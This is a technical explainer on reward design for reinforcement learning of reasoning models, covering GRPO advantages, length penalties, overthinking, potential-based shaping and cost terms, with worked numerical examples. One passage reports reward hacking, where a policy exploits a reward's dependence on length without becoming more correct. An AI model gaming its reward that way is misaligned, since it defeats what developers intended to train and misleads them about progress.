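# Reward design for efficiency and novelty in AI reasoning

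## How rewards train a reasoning model

Reward design means choosing the score that a developer uses to train an AI model through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. For math and programming problems, the natural score is correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers add other terms to the score. Some subtract points for computation or time to make the model's reasoning more efficient, and others add points for novelty, meaning reasoning unlike what the model already produces.

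Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known early examples. The length of the chain of thought matters because providers bill for a model's output by the token, which is a word or part of one. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that reasoning models often generate thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer.

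### One training update

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with a known answer, or runs tests on code. Much of the research runs RLVR with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each GRPO update has four steps.

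1. The policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs) produces a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; Lee and colleagues used 16.
2. The checking program gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group.
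4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

The formula for the third step is short. For rollout i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the two correct rollouts get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Other mixtures come out less evenly:

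| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for each rollout's advantage. When k of G rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)). A single correct rollout among sixteen therefore gets an advantage of about 3.9.

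Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected. In the fourth step, the algorithm divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping the ratio keeps each update small. Huang and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28, so once a token in a correct rollout has become 1.28 times as likely as before, making it more likely doesn't increase the objective further.

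GRPO needs less memory and computation than its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion parameters and raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. It used a trained reward model to provide the rewards. RLVR keeps the algorithm but replaces the reward model with a checking program.

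### What a correctness-only reward leaves out

A reward for correctness alone includes no penalty for length. As Lee and colleagues point out, a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. They add that this encourages long outputs, which goes a little too far. An equal reward favors neither short nor long outputs, so any pressure toward longer ones must come from something else.

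The other gap appears in the last row of the table. When every rollout in a group is right, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every rollout is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, lists unanimous groups among the failures practitioners encounter. Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten will get every rollout right in 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of sixteen. A model with a 2% chance of success will get every rollout wrong in 72% of groups of sixteen and 27% of groups of 64. This is one practical reason for large groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the wider field, notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per problem than other methods, because the advantage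 depends entirely on comparison with the other samples.

When all sixteen rollouts in a group are correct, or all sixteen fail, they earn the same correctness reward, and an added term can rank them. A length penalty favors the shortest of the correct rollouts, and a novelty bonus favors the least familiar of the failures. The resulting advantages carry no information about correctness, because correctness did not vary within the group. Novelty bonuses are also meant to keep outputs diverse, since a policy that keeps repeating a few outputs stops finding new solutions. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list a collapse in diversity among the weaknesses of RLVR in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

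### Overthinking

The case for penalizing length rests largely on overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes as using computation on thought tokens that bring little or no gain in performance on simple queries. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of the problem. In it, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview was asked for 2 plus 3 and wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution was correct and took only 39. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as conventional language models did (1,953% more).

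Chen and colleagues tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary school to competition level, and used another language model to split each response into separate solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer, the first solution already contained it, and that solution generally used less than 60% of the tokens. Both models also wrote more solutions for easy problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 on the two easiest levels of MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 3.9 on the two hardest, although its total token count rose with difficulty. This analysis counts everything after the first correct answer as waste, which is harsh because checking is useful whenever a first answer might be wrong.

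How much the extra tokens improve accuracy depends on the problem. On the elementary set, QwQ scored 96.9% with 742 tokens per problem, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model, scored 96.3% with 213. On MATH500, QwQ scored 93.0% with 2,408 tokens, and the conventional model scored 86.8% with 593. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in more than output length, but *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern across many models. Models that used no thinking tokens scored between 81% and 97% on its simple questions and between 3.5% and 32% on its hard ones.

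*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found the opposite fault in QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics, where the models dropped promising lines of reasoning too early. They jumped to a new idea, often with the word "alternatively", and did so more in responses that ended up wrong. A uniform penalty per token discourages a wasted tenth solution to 2 plus 3, but it equally discourages the persistence that a hard problem needs.

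### How GRPO itself can lengthen wrong answers

Some of the length may come from the training algorithm. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging over the group, so it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division biases the result. Suppose two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000. Each token receives a weight of −0.005 in the short rollout and −0.0005 in the long one, so the update penalises each token of the long mistake one-tenth as much. Over many updates, wrong answers should therefore get longer. Among correct rollouts, the division favours short ones, because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly.

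Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), that replaces the division by length with division by a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH problems with each version. In both runs, the rollouts grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced substantially shorter wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought also lengthened steadily during training, which many observers took as a sign of emerging self-reflection. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's bias may account for part of that lengthening. Because their experiment changed two things at once, it cannot show how much of the effect came from changing the division by length.

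Other measurements point the same way but don't settle the size of the effect. *R²PO* (2026) tested a model on 100 grade-school problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO also wrote longer wrong answers than right ones. Some of that gap doesn't come from GRPO, since the model in *R²PO* already wrote more when it was wrong before GRPO training. This would be expected if harder problems lead to both longer answers and more errors. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes that the bias is important in GRPO. It argues that correct and incorrect rollouts contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so their opposing effects on length largely cancel,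 and that the bias does real damage only in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes its probability ratios over whole sequences.

The repair has drawbacks too. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier. Huang and colleagues identify a more specific problem: if every token in the group counts equally, correct and incorrect rollouts get unequal weight when their lengths differ. When incorrect rollouts average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the push against errors counts double. They compared the two averaging rules on two small Qwen models and two sets of training problems. Weighting tokens equally gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four comparisons and lower in the other, with gaps between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. Their own compromise, which averages over tokens separately within the correct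 and the incorrect rollouts, had the best final accuracy in three of the four. These differences are too small to make one rule the clear choice, but they do mean that a developer should record how length changes under the plain correctness reward before attributing a change in length to a new length term.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and two ways to go wrong

The rewards discussed so far are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps. Suppose a problem asks for the number of minutes in three and a half days, and a rollout reads "3.5 × 24 = 84 hours; 84 × 60 = 5,140 minutes". The correct answer is 5,040. An outcome reward gives this rollout 0, while a process reward might give 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, which locates the mistake.

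Pan and colleagues define an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, while a step-level reward can be nonzero at the end of each step. In *DeepSeekMath*, the process version of GRPO normalises all the step scores in a group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. The advantage of the tokens in "3.5 × 24 = 84" would therefore include the score for the multiplication that follows. Process rewards give more frequent feedback, but they require a way to grade the steps, and *DeepSeekMath* used a trained model that made errors.

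Either kind of reward is open to reward hacking, where the policy earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a case in which the reward was a continuous score that tracked correctness but also fell with length. Even among correct rollouts, the average score dropped from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those just under the token limit. Training on the uncorrected score made rollouts 35.2% shorter, while training with the strongest correction for length made them 33.6% longer. The researchers attribute both changes to the policy exploiting whatever dependence on length the reward still had, since neither change made the answers more correct.

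Shortcut learning is a different fault, in which the model relies on a cue or a simple procedure that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a training set of calendar problems might contain only dates in ordinary years. A model that always gives February 28 days will answer that 13 days separate 20 February from 5 March, and the checker will rightly mark this correct. In a leap year the answer is 14. The reward made no error on any training problem, so inspecting the reward alone would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires testing the model on problems from outside the training set.

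### When an added term changes what is best

Reinforcement learning had a theory of added reward terms long before reasoning models existed. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, meaning that the behaviour which earned the most before the addition still earns the most after it. Their answer was a term of the form

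F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′. For a language model the state is the problem plus the tokens written so far. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to a state, such as an estimate of how close the solution is, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Researchers call such a term potential-based shaping.

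Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of rollouts on the same problem because the intermediate potentials cancel. Suppose γ is 1 and a finished rollout has a potential of 0, so each step earns the change in potential. A rollout that passes through potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0 collects +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which sum to −0.2. Another that passes through 0.2, 0.1 and 0 collects −0.1 and −0.1, which also sum to −0.2. The total is always minus the potential of the starting state. In GRPO with one reward per rollout, subtracting the group mean would remove this constant, so this kind of shaping can help only where the algorithm credits individual steps.

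*Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from predictions of remaining length, points out that the guarantee no longer applies directly if developers update the potential along with the policy during training. The guarantee also concerns the optimal policy, which real training seldom reaches. For that reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) suggests that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, including those below the best.

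*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any added term outside this form may make a worse policy optimal. Length penalties and novelty bonuses generally fall outside it, because their totals differ from one rollout to the next. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the example of a bonus repeated at every step, which can favour longer attempts merely because they contain more steps. A per-token penalty can wrongly favour shorter ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token is penalised 0.0002, a policy that writes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time earns 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 on average, while one that writes 200 tokens and is right 60% of the time earns 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. The second policy scores higher even though it is right much less often.

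Designers sometimes want the reward to change which policy is optimal, because they want reasoning that uses less compute. *SHAPE* (2026) starts from a potential-based term and lowers γ as a stretch of reasoning grows longer, which in effect penalizes length. It deliberately gives up strict invariance and keeps a weaker guarantee, that a correct solution of any length receives a higher reward than an incorrect one. That guarantee alone does not protect accuracy. In the example above, the lowest reward for a correct rollout is 0.60 and the highest for an incorrect one is −0.04, yet the less accurate policy still has the higher average reward.

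## Writing a reward term for computational cost

Most published cost terms count tokens. The training software already has the count for every rollout, and providers bill by it. But the count only approximates what a developer spends, and a model trained to write fewer tokens can use more of another resource.

### What to count

Generating a token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic to pass it through the model's layers, plus a step called attention, which compares it with every earlier token. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, note that the total computation for attention grows with the square of the length, while the memory for earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length. One rollout of 8,000 tokens needs about 32 million comparisons, while eight rollouts of 1,000 need about 4 million in total for the same number of tokens. A flat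 penalty per token is therefore too small for long rollouts if it is meant to reflect arithmetic.

A token count can also miss computation that happens outside the text. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces stretches of written reasoning with vectors, each standing in for up to five tokens. Its reward penalizes only the reasoning tokens that the main model writes, although two small added networks also do some of the computation. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the system wrote 58% fewer reasoning tokens on Llama-3.2-1B and 53% fewer on the larger Qwen3-4B. But elapsed time improved more on the larger model, because the added networks need about the same amount of computation on both, which is a smaller share of the larger model's total.

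Money and tool calls come apart from token counts more sharply. Suppose output tokens cost $10 per million, input tokens cost $2 per million, and each web search costs $0.01. A rollout that writes 1,000 tokens costs $0.010. Another writes only 300 tokens but makes two searches, which return 4,000 tokens for the model to read. It costs $0.003 + $0.020 + $0.008 = $0.031. A charge on written tokens favours the rollout with the searches, which costs three times as much. For a model that uses tools, it is safer to add up the bill:

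cost = (output tokens × output price) + (input tokens × input price) + (tool calls × price per call)

The developer also has to decide which output tokens count toward the penalty. If it penalizes only the chain of thought, the policy could move its reasoning into the final answer.

### Fixed prices and hard limits

The simplest cost term is a linear penalty, which subtracts the same amount for every token:

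R = correct − α × L / L_max

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, L is the length of the rollout, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and α is the penalty on a rollout of maximum length. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this penalty. Its advantage is that each token lowers the reward by an explicit amount, α/L_max, so a developer can work out how much accuracy a saving in tokens is worth. It is easy to miss that raising L_max from 4,000 to 8,000 without changing α halves the penalty per token. The larger weakness is that the penalty per token is the same on hard problems as on easy ones. The formula also penalizes wrong rollouts for their length, so when every rollout in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward.

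Truncation replaces the price with a limit:

R = correct if L ≤ limit, otherwise 0

A hard token limit suits a developer who must cap the worst case and has no view on how much each token should reduce the reward. It gives no incentive to be brief below the limit, and a correct rollout that exceeds it by even one token gets the same reward as a wrong one. If every rollout in a group exceeds the limit, the group contributes nothing to the update. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives over-length rollouts −1 and wrong answers within the limit 0, so a quick wrong guess gets a higher reward than a long attempt that exceeds the limit.

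### Requested budgets and targets

Both of those formulas fix the trade-off during training, but users may want to choose it for each question. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, made this possible by adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem and penalising any deviation from the requested length:

R = correct − α × |requested length − L|

They set α to 0.0003, drew requested lengths at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 700 steps. A correct answer that is 500 tokens longer or shorter than requested earns 0.85. A correct answer that is off by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

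On mathematics problems, L1's average length over a test set was within about 3% of the requested length. Individual answers can miss by more, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in the average. On test sets outside mathematics, the average was off by 20% to 40%. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's answers were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than those of S1, a method that controls length by cutting the reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait".

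The exact-length reward also pays for padding. If 200 tokens would solve a problem and the user requests 2,000, stopping early costs 0.54, and nothing in the formula checks whether the extra tokens do any reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the request as a ceiling:

R = correct × clip(α × (requested length − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and one slightly over still earns more than a wrong answer. L1 uses this slope instead of a hard cutoff because GRPO needs differences in reward to learn from. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same base model trained without length instructions, while L1-Exact scored about 1% lower.

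The Korean company Naver also used the method. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it trained its reasoning model on the exact reward for about 300 steps and then on the ceiling version for about 100, using five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

A step function also uses a target length, but it pays a fixed bonus for meeting it. One simple version is

R = correct × (1 + b) if L ≤ target, otherwise correct

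with b as the bonus. Unlike truncation, this formula keeps a long correct answer above a wrong one. It still gives no credit for shortening an answer that already meets the target, or for shortening one that remains over it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*, introduced a step reward called LASER and tested their methods on five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their best-known figures are a 5.3-point gain on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 64% fewer tokens. Those belong to LASER-D, a variant that adapts to the problem's difficulty and to the stage of training, so they say little about a fixed target.

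### Comparing each answer with other correct answers

Any fixed price, limit or target has to suit easy and hard problems at once. Arora and Zanette avoid setting one by comparing each correct rollout with the other correct rollouts on the same problem:

R = correct × (1 − α × sigmoid(z)), where z = (L − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are computed over only the correct rollouts. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps z to a number between 0 and 1, near 0 for a rollout much shorter than average and near 1 for one much longer. Wrong rollouts receive a reward of 0 at any length, so every correct rollout receives a higher reward than any wrong one as long as α is below 1.

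In this example, three of four rollouts on one problem are correct, at 400, 1,000 and 2,600 tokens, and the fourth is wrong, at 200. The table shows their scores under a linear penalty of 0.3 × L/4,000, a truncation limit of 2,000 tokens, and the relative penalty with α = 0.4.

| Rollout | Linear | Truncation | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.970 | 1 | 0.893 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.925 | 1 | 0.836 |
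| Correct, 2,600 tokens | 0.805 | 0 | 0.681 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.015 | 0 | 0 |

The correct rollouts have a mean length of 1,333 tokens and a standard deviation of 929. The longest has z = 1.36 and a sigmoid of 0.80, so its entry in the relative column is 1 − 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.68.

Under truncation, GRPO would give the two shorter correct rollouts an advantage of +1 and the other two −1, so the update would discourage the long correct solution as much as the wrong answer. The linear and relative penalties both rank the four rollouts sensibly, but they respond differently to a change in scale. If the correct rollouts had taken 40, 100 and 260 tokens, their rewards under the relative penalty would be the same as before, while the reward gap between the shortest and longest under the linear penalty would shrink from 0.165 to 0.0165.

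*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) objects to relative penalties because they lose sensitivity to actual length. In an extreme case, with three correct rollouts of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 tokens, the shortest receives 0.909 and the longest 0.691. That gap of 0.22, for two tokens, is slightly larger than the gap for 2,200 tokens in the table. The paper instead uses the length L directly, through the factor 1 + α/L^γ. With α = 100 and γ = 1, cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 raises the factor from 1.5 to 2, while cutting one from 2,100 to 2,000 raises it by only 0.002. The pressure falls mainly on answers that are already short, which the method treats as a sign of an easy problem.

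One very long answer can also distort a relative penalty. Suppose four correct rollouts have 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. With α = 0.4, the shortest earns 0.23 more than the longest. If a fifth correct rollout has 16,000 tokens, the gap between the same two rollouts falls to 0.01, because the standard deviation grows from 224 tokens to more than 6,000. *ERR+* (2026) identifies this problem in linear schemes and proposes tanh, which, like the sigmoid, limits how far one rollout can move the reward. This caps the penalty on the outlier but can't restore the differences among the other four, because dividing by the standard deviation has already nearly erased them.

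### What the relative penalty saved

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, on 3,200 mathematics problems. Each run lasted only 100 reinforcement learning steps and took about 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. They repeated every setting with three random seeds. The 7B model's average results were:

| Setting | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
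|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,547 | 92.0% | 4,086 | 93.2% | 12,837 | 56.3% |
| α = 0 | 1,271 | 92.6% | 3,416 | 92.7% | 11,800 | 54.1% |
| α = 0.1 | 528 | 90.3% | 2,568 | 91.0% | 10,802 | 53.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 263 | 87.2% | 2,121 | 89.1% | 9,410 | 52.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 133 | 83.6% | 1,678 | 84.4% | 8,798 | 49.9% |

At α = 0.1, the model used 66% fewer tokens than the original on GSM8K, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 16% fewer on AIME. Accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 percentage points, respectively. Token use fell most on the easiest problems, which Arora and Zanette attribute to more waste in the original answers. At α = 0.4, the GSM8K answers were less than a tenth of their original length, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points.

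The α = 0 row shows how much of the saving came from training without a length penalty. Arora and Zanette traced this part to a length bias in their software, which standard GRPO shares. When they removed the bias, training at α = 0 no longer changed the length. Compared with the α = 0 run, the penalty at α = 0.1 saved 25% on MATH500 rather than 37%. The penalty accounted for even less of the saving in the 1.5B model, whose MATH500 answers fell from 5,278 tokens to 3,077 at α = 0 and to 2,536 at α = 0.1. About four-fifths of that reduction did not come from the penalty.

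Losses can also be larger outside mathematics. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, the 1.5B model scored 45.0% before training, 39.0% at α = 0 and 32.9% at α = 0.1, though results varied by 7 to 9 points between seeds. The same model lost only 1.4 points on MATH500 at α = 0.1, so testing it only on mathematics would have missed most of the loss.

An alternative that needs no training is to stop the original model at a token limit and mark unfinished answers wrong. Arora and Zanette report that this performs poorly across their five test sets. On MATH500, an 8,000-token limit gave the original 7B model 88.9% accuracy with 3,316 tokens on average, while the model trained at α = 0.2 scored 89.1% with 2,121. On AIME, however, a 16,000-token limit gave 54.3% with 10,467 tokens, about the same as training at α = 0.1. The 1.3-point gap between them is too small to favour either, because the test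 has only 30 problems.

Arora and Zanette also prove that their reward has an optimum at which the model gives the shortest correct answer to every problem. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that these responses include a correct one for every problem. A small model after 100 steps is far from that optimum, so the accuracy losses in the table don't contradict the proof. The size of α still determines how much accuracy the model loses during training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests values of α up to 1.0, at which the longest correct rollout in the worked example would earn only 0.20.

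### A price that was too high

An appendix to *Selective Latent Thinking* shows what happens when the price of a token is badly out of scale. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and the reward

R = correct − 0.005 × L

This model already wrote short answers, averaging about 78 tokens on GSM8K. A penalty of 0.005 per token subtracts 0.39 from the maximum reward of 1 for an answer of that length, and a correct answer longer than 200 tokens gets a negative reward. After 50 steps, the average length on GSM8K had fallen from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

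Accuracy minus the charge, the measure used in the reward, improved from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. The last two columns of the table repeat this calculation for all four test sets. We computed these totals from the published test scores because Xie and colleagues do not report them.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy minus charge, before | Accuracy minus charge, after |
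|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 | 29.4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 | 39.5 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 | 16.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 | 17.7 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

A penalty of 0.005 per token makes each token worth half a percentage point of accuracy. On GSM8K, the model lost 18.3 points and saved 49 tokens, or 0.37 points per token, so its total reward rose. On MultiArith it lost 0.59 points per token, so the total fell slightly. Losing a third of the correct answers on GSM8K was unacceptable, but the reward did not reflect this because the developer had already set the exchange rate between accuracy and tokens.

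Xie and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that penalising the length of an explicit chain of thought is not enough, but the evidence is weaker than that because they report only one penalty size on one small model. Their own method used a larger penalty, 0.01 per written reasoning token, and reached 46.5% on GSM8K with 32 tokens. However, it applied the penalty only to correct answers and could compress its reasoning into vectors, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

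### Choosing a starting price

The Llama result suggests working in the opposite direction, from an acceptable trade to a price:

price per token = accuracy one would give up / tokens saved per answer

A developer who would accept one percentage point less accuracy to save 500 tokens per answer should start with a penalty of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 per token. The linear penalty in the worked example makes a percentage point of accuracy worth 133 tokens per answer. In the Llama experiment, a point was worth two tokens.

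When the costs are in money, the developer can divide them by the value of a correct answer. Suppose each wrong answer costs $0.50 to fix, so a correct answer is worth $0.50. At $10 per million output tokens, the penalty per token is $0.00001/$0.50 = 0.00002. A web search that costs $0.01 gets a penalty of 0.02. The reward can then include both tokens and tool calls without an arbitrary weight between them.

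A useful check is to multiply the per-token penalty by the length of the longest rollout allowed. At 16,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.00002 per token subtracts 0.32 from the reward, so even the longest correct answer still scores higher than an immediate wrong one. If the product is above 1, the longest correct answer scores lower.

A relative penalty doesn't subtract a fixed amount of reward per token, so the developer has to measure the tradeoff between tokens and accuracy in trial runs. On MATH500, raising α from 0 to 0.1 saved Arora and Zanette's 7B model about 500 tokens for each point of accuracy it lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 saved 235 tokens per point, and going from 0.2 to 0.4 saved only 94. A developer who wants to save at least 500 tokens per point would stop at about 0.1. These rates are rough, since accuracy at α = 0.2 varied by 2 points between seeds, and they differ between test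 sets. The run at α = 0 is essential because without it, the increase to 0.1 would look better than it was.

Standard GRPO can cancel the choice of penalty size because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and the rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest rollout gets an advantage of (α/2)/(α/√12) = √3, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette trained with this division, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply. They therefore left it out and used each rollout's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. Linear penalties have the same problem. In a group of correct answers, standard GRPO computes practically the same advantages with a coefficient of 0.00002 as with 0.005, the value at which Llama-3.2-1B lost a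 third of its correct answers.

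## Combining the cost term with correctness

A length penalty can be small, apply only to correct answers and still ruin a model, because of the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Suppose all four rollouts on a problem are correct and the reward is 1 − 0.3 × L/4,000:

| Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.970 | +0.87 |
| 600 | 0.955 | +0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | +0.17 |
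| 2,600 | 0.805 | −1.68 |

The longest answer in this all-correct group gets a much higher reward than any wrong answer could, but its advantage is −1.68. A wrong answer in a half-correct group has an advantage of only −1, so the update penalizes this correct answer more than an ordinary mistake. Reducing the cost term's coefficient doesn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient when every answer is correct.

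Discouraging the longest answer in an all-correct group is useful if the extra tokens are only repetition, but if they contain checks that a harder problem would need, the policy learns to skip those checks. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, 44% of groups of sixteen are all correct.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) shows that some correct answers in such a group must get a negative advantage, however small the penalty. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if the short answers get positive advantages, the long ones must get negative ones. But these can be small. An algorithm that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the longest answer an advantage of −0.11, and a smaller penalty coefficient would bring it closer to zero.

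In a group that also contains wrong answers, a long correct answer usually keeps a positive advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with three correct and three wrong answers. Arora and Zanette's relative penalty cuts the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest falls from 1 to −0.17. Those rewards correspond to α = 1, an extreme setting. At α = 0.4 the same answer would have an advantage of about +0.69, and its advantage would turn negative only above roughly α = 0.9. With a moderate penalty, long correct answers therefore risk a negative advantage mainly in all-correct groups.

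### Eleven rewards on one small model

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs under standard GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, changing only the reward. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. Many runs ended in reward collapse, a sharp and lasting fall in both reasoning length and accuracy.

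In the central comparison, correct answers received a bonus of 0.3 × (1 − L/8,192), while β, the weight of a second length term for wrong answers, varied. The table shows MATH500 accuracy and average token count.

| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
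| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 87.6% / 2,912 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. Without that term, one of two runs collapsed, although they differed only in random seed.

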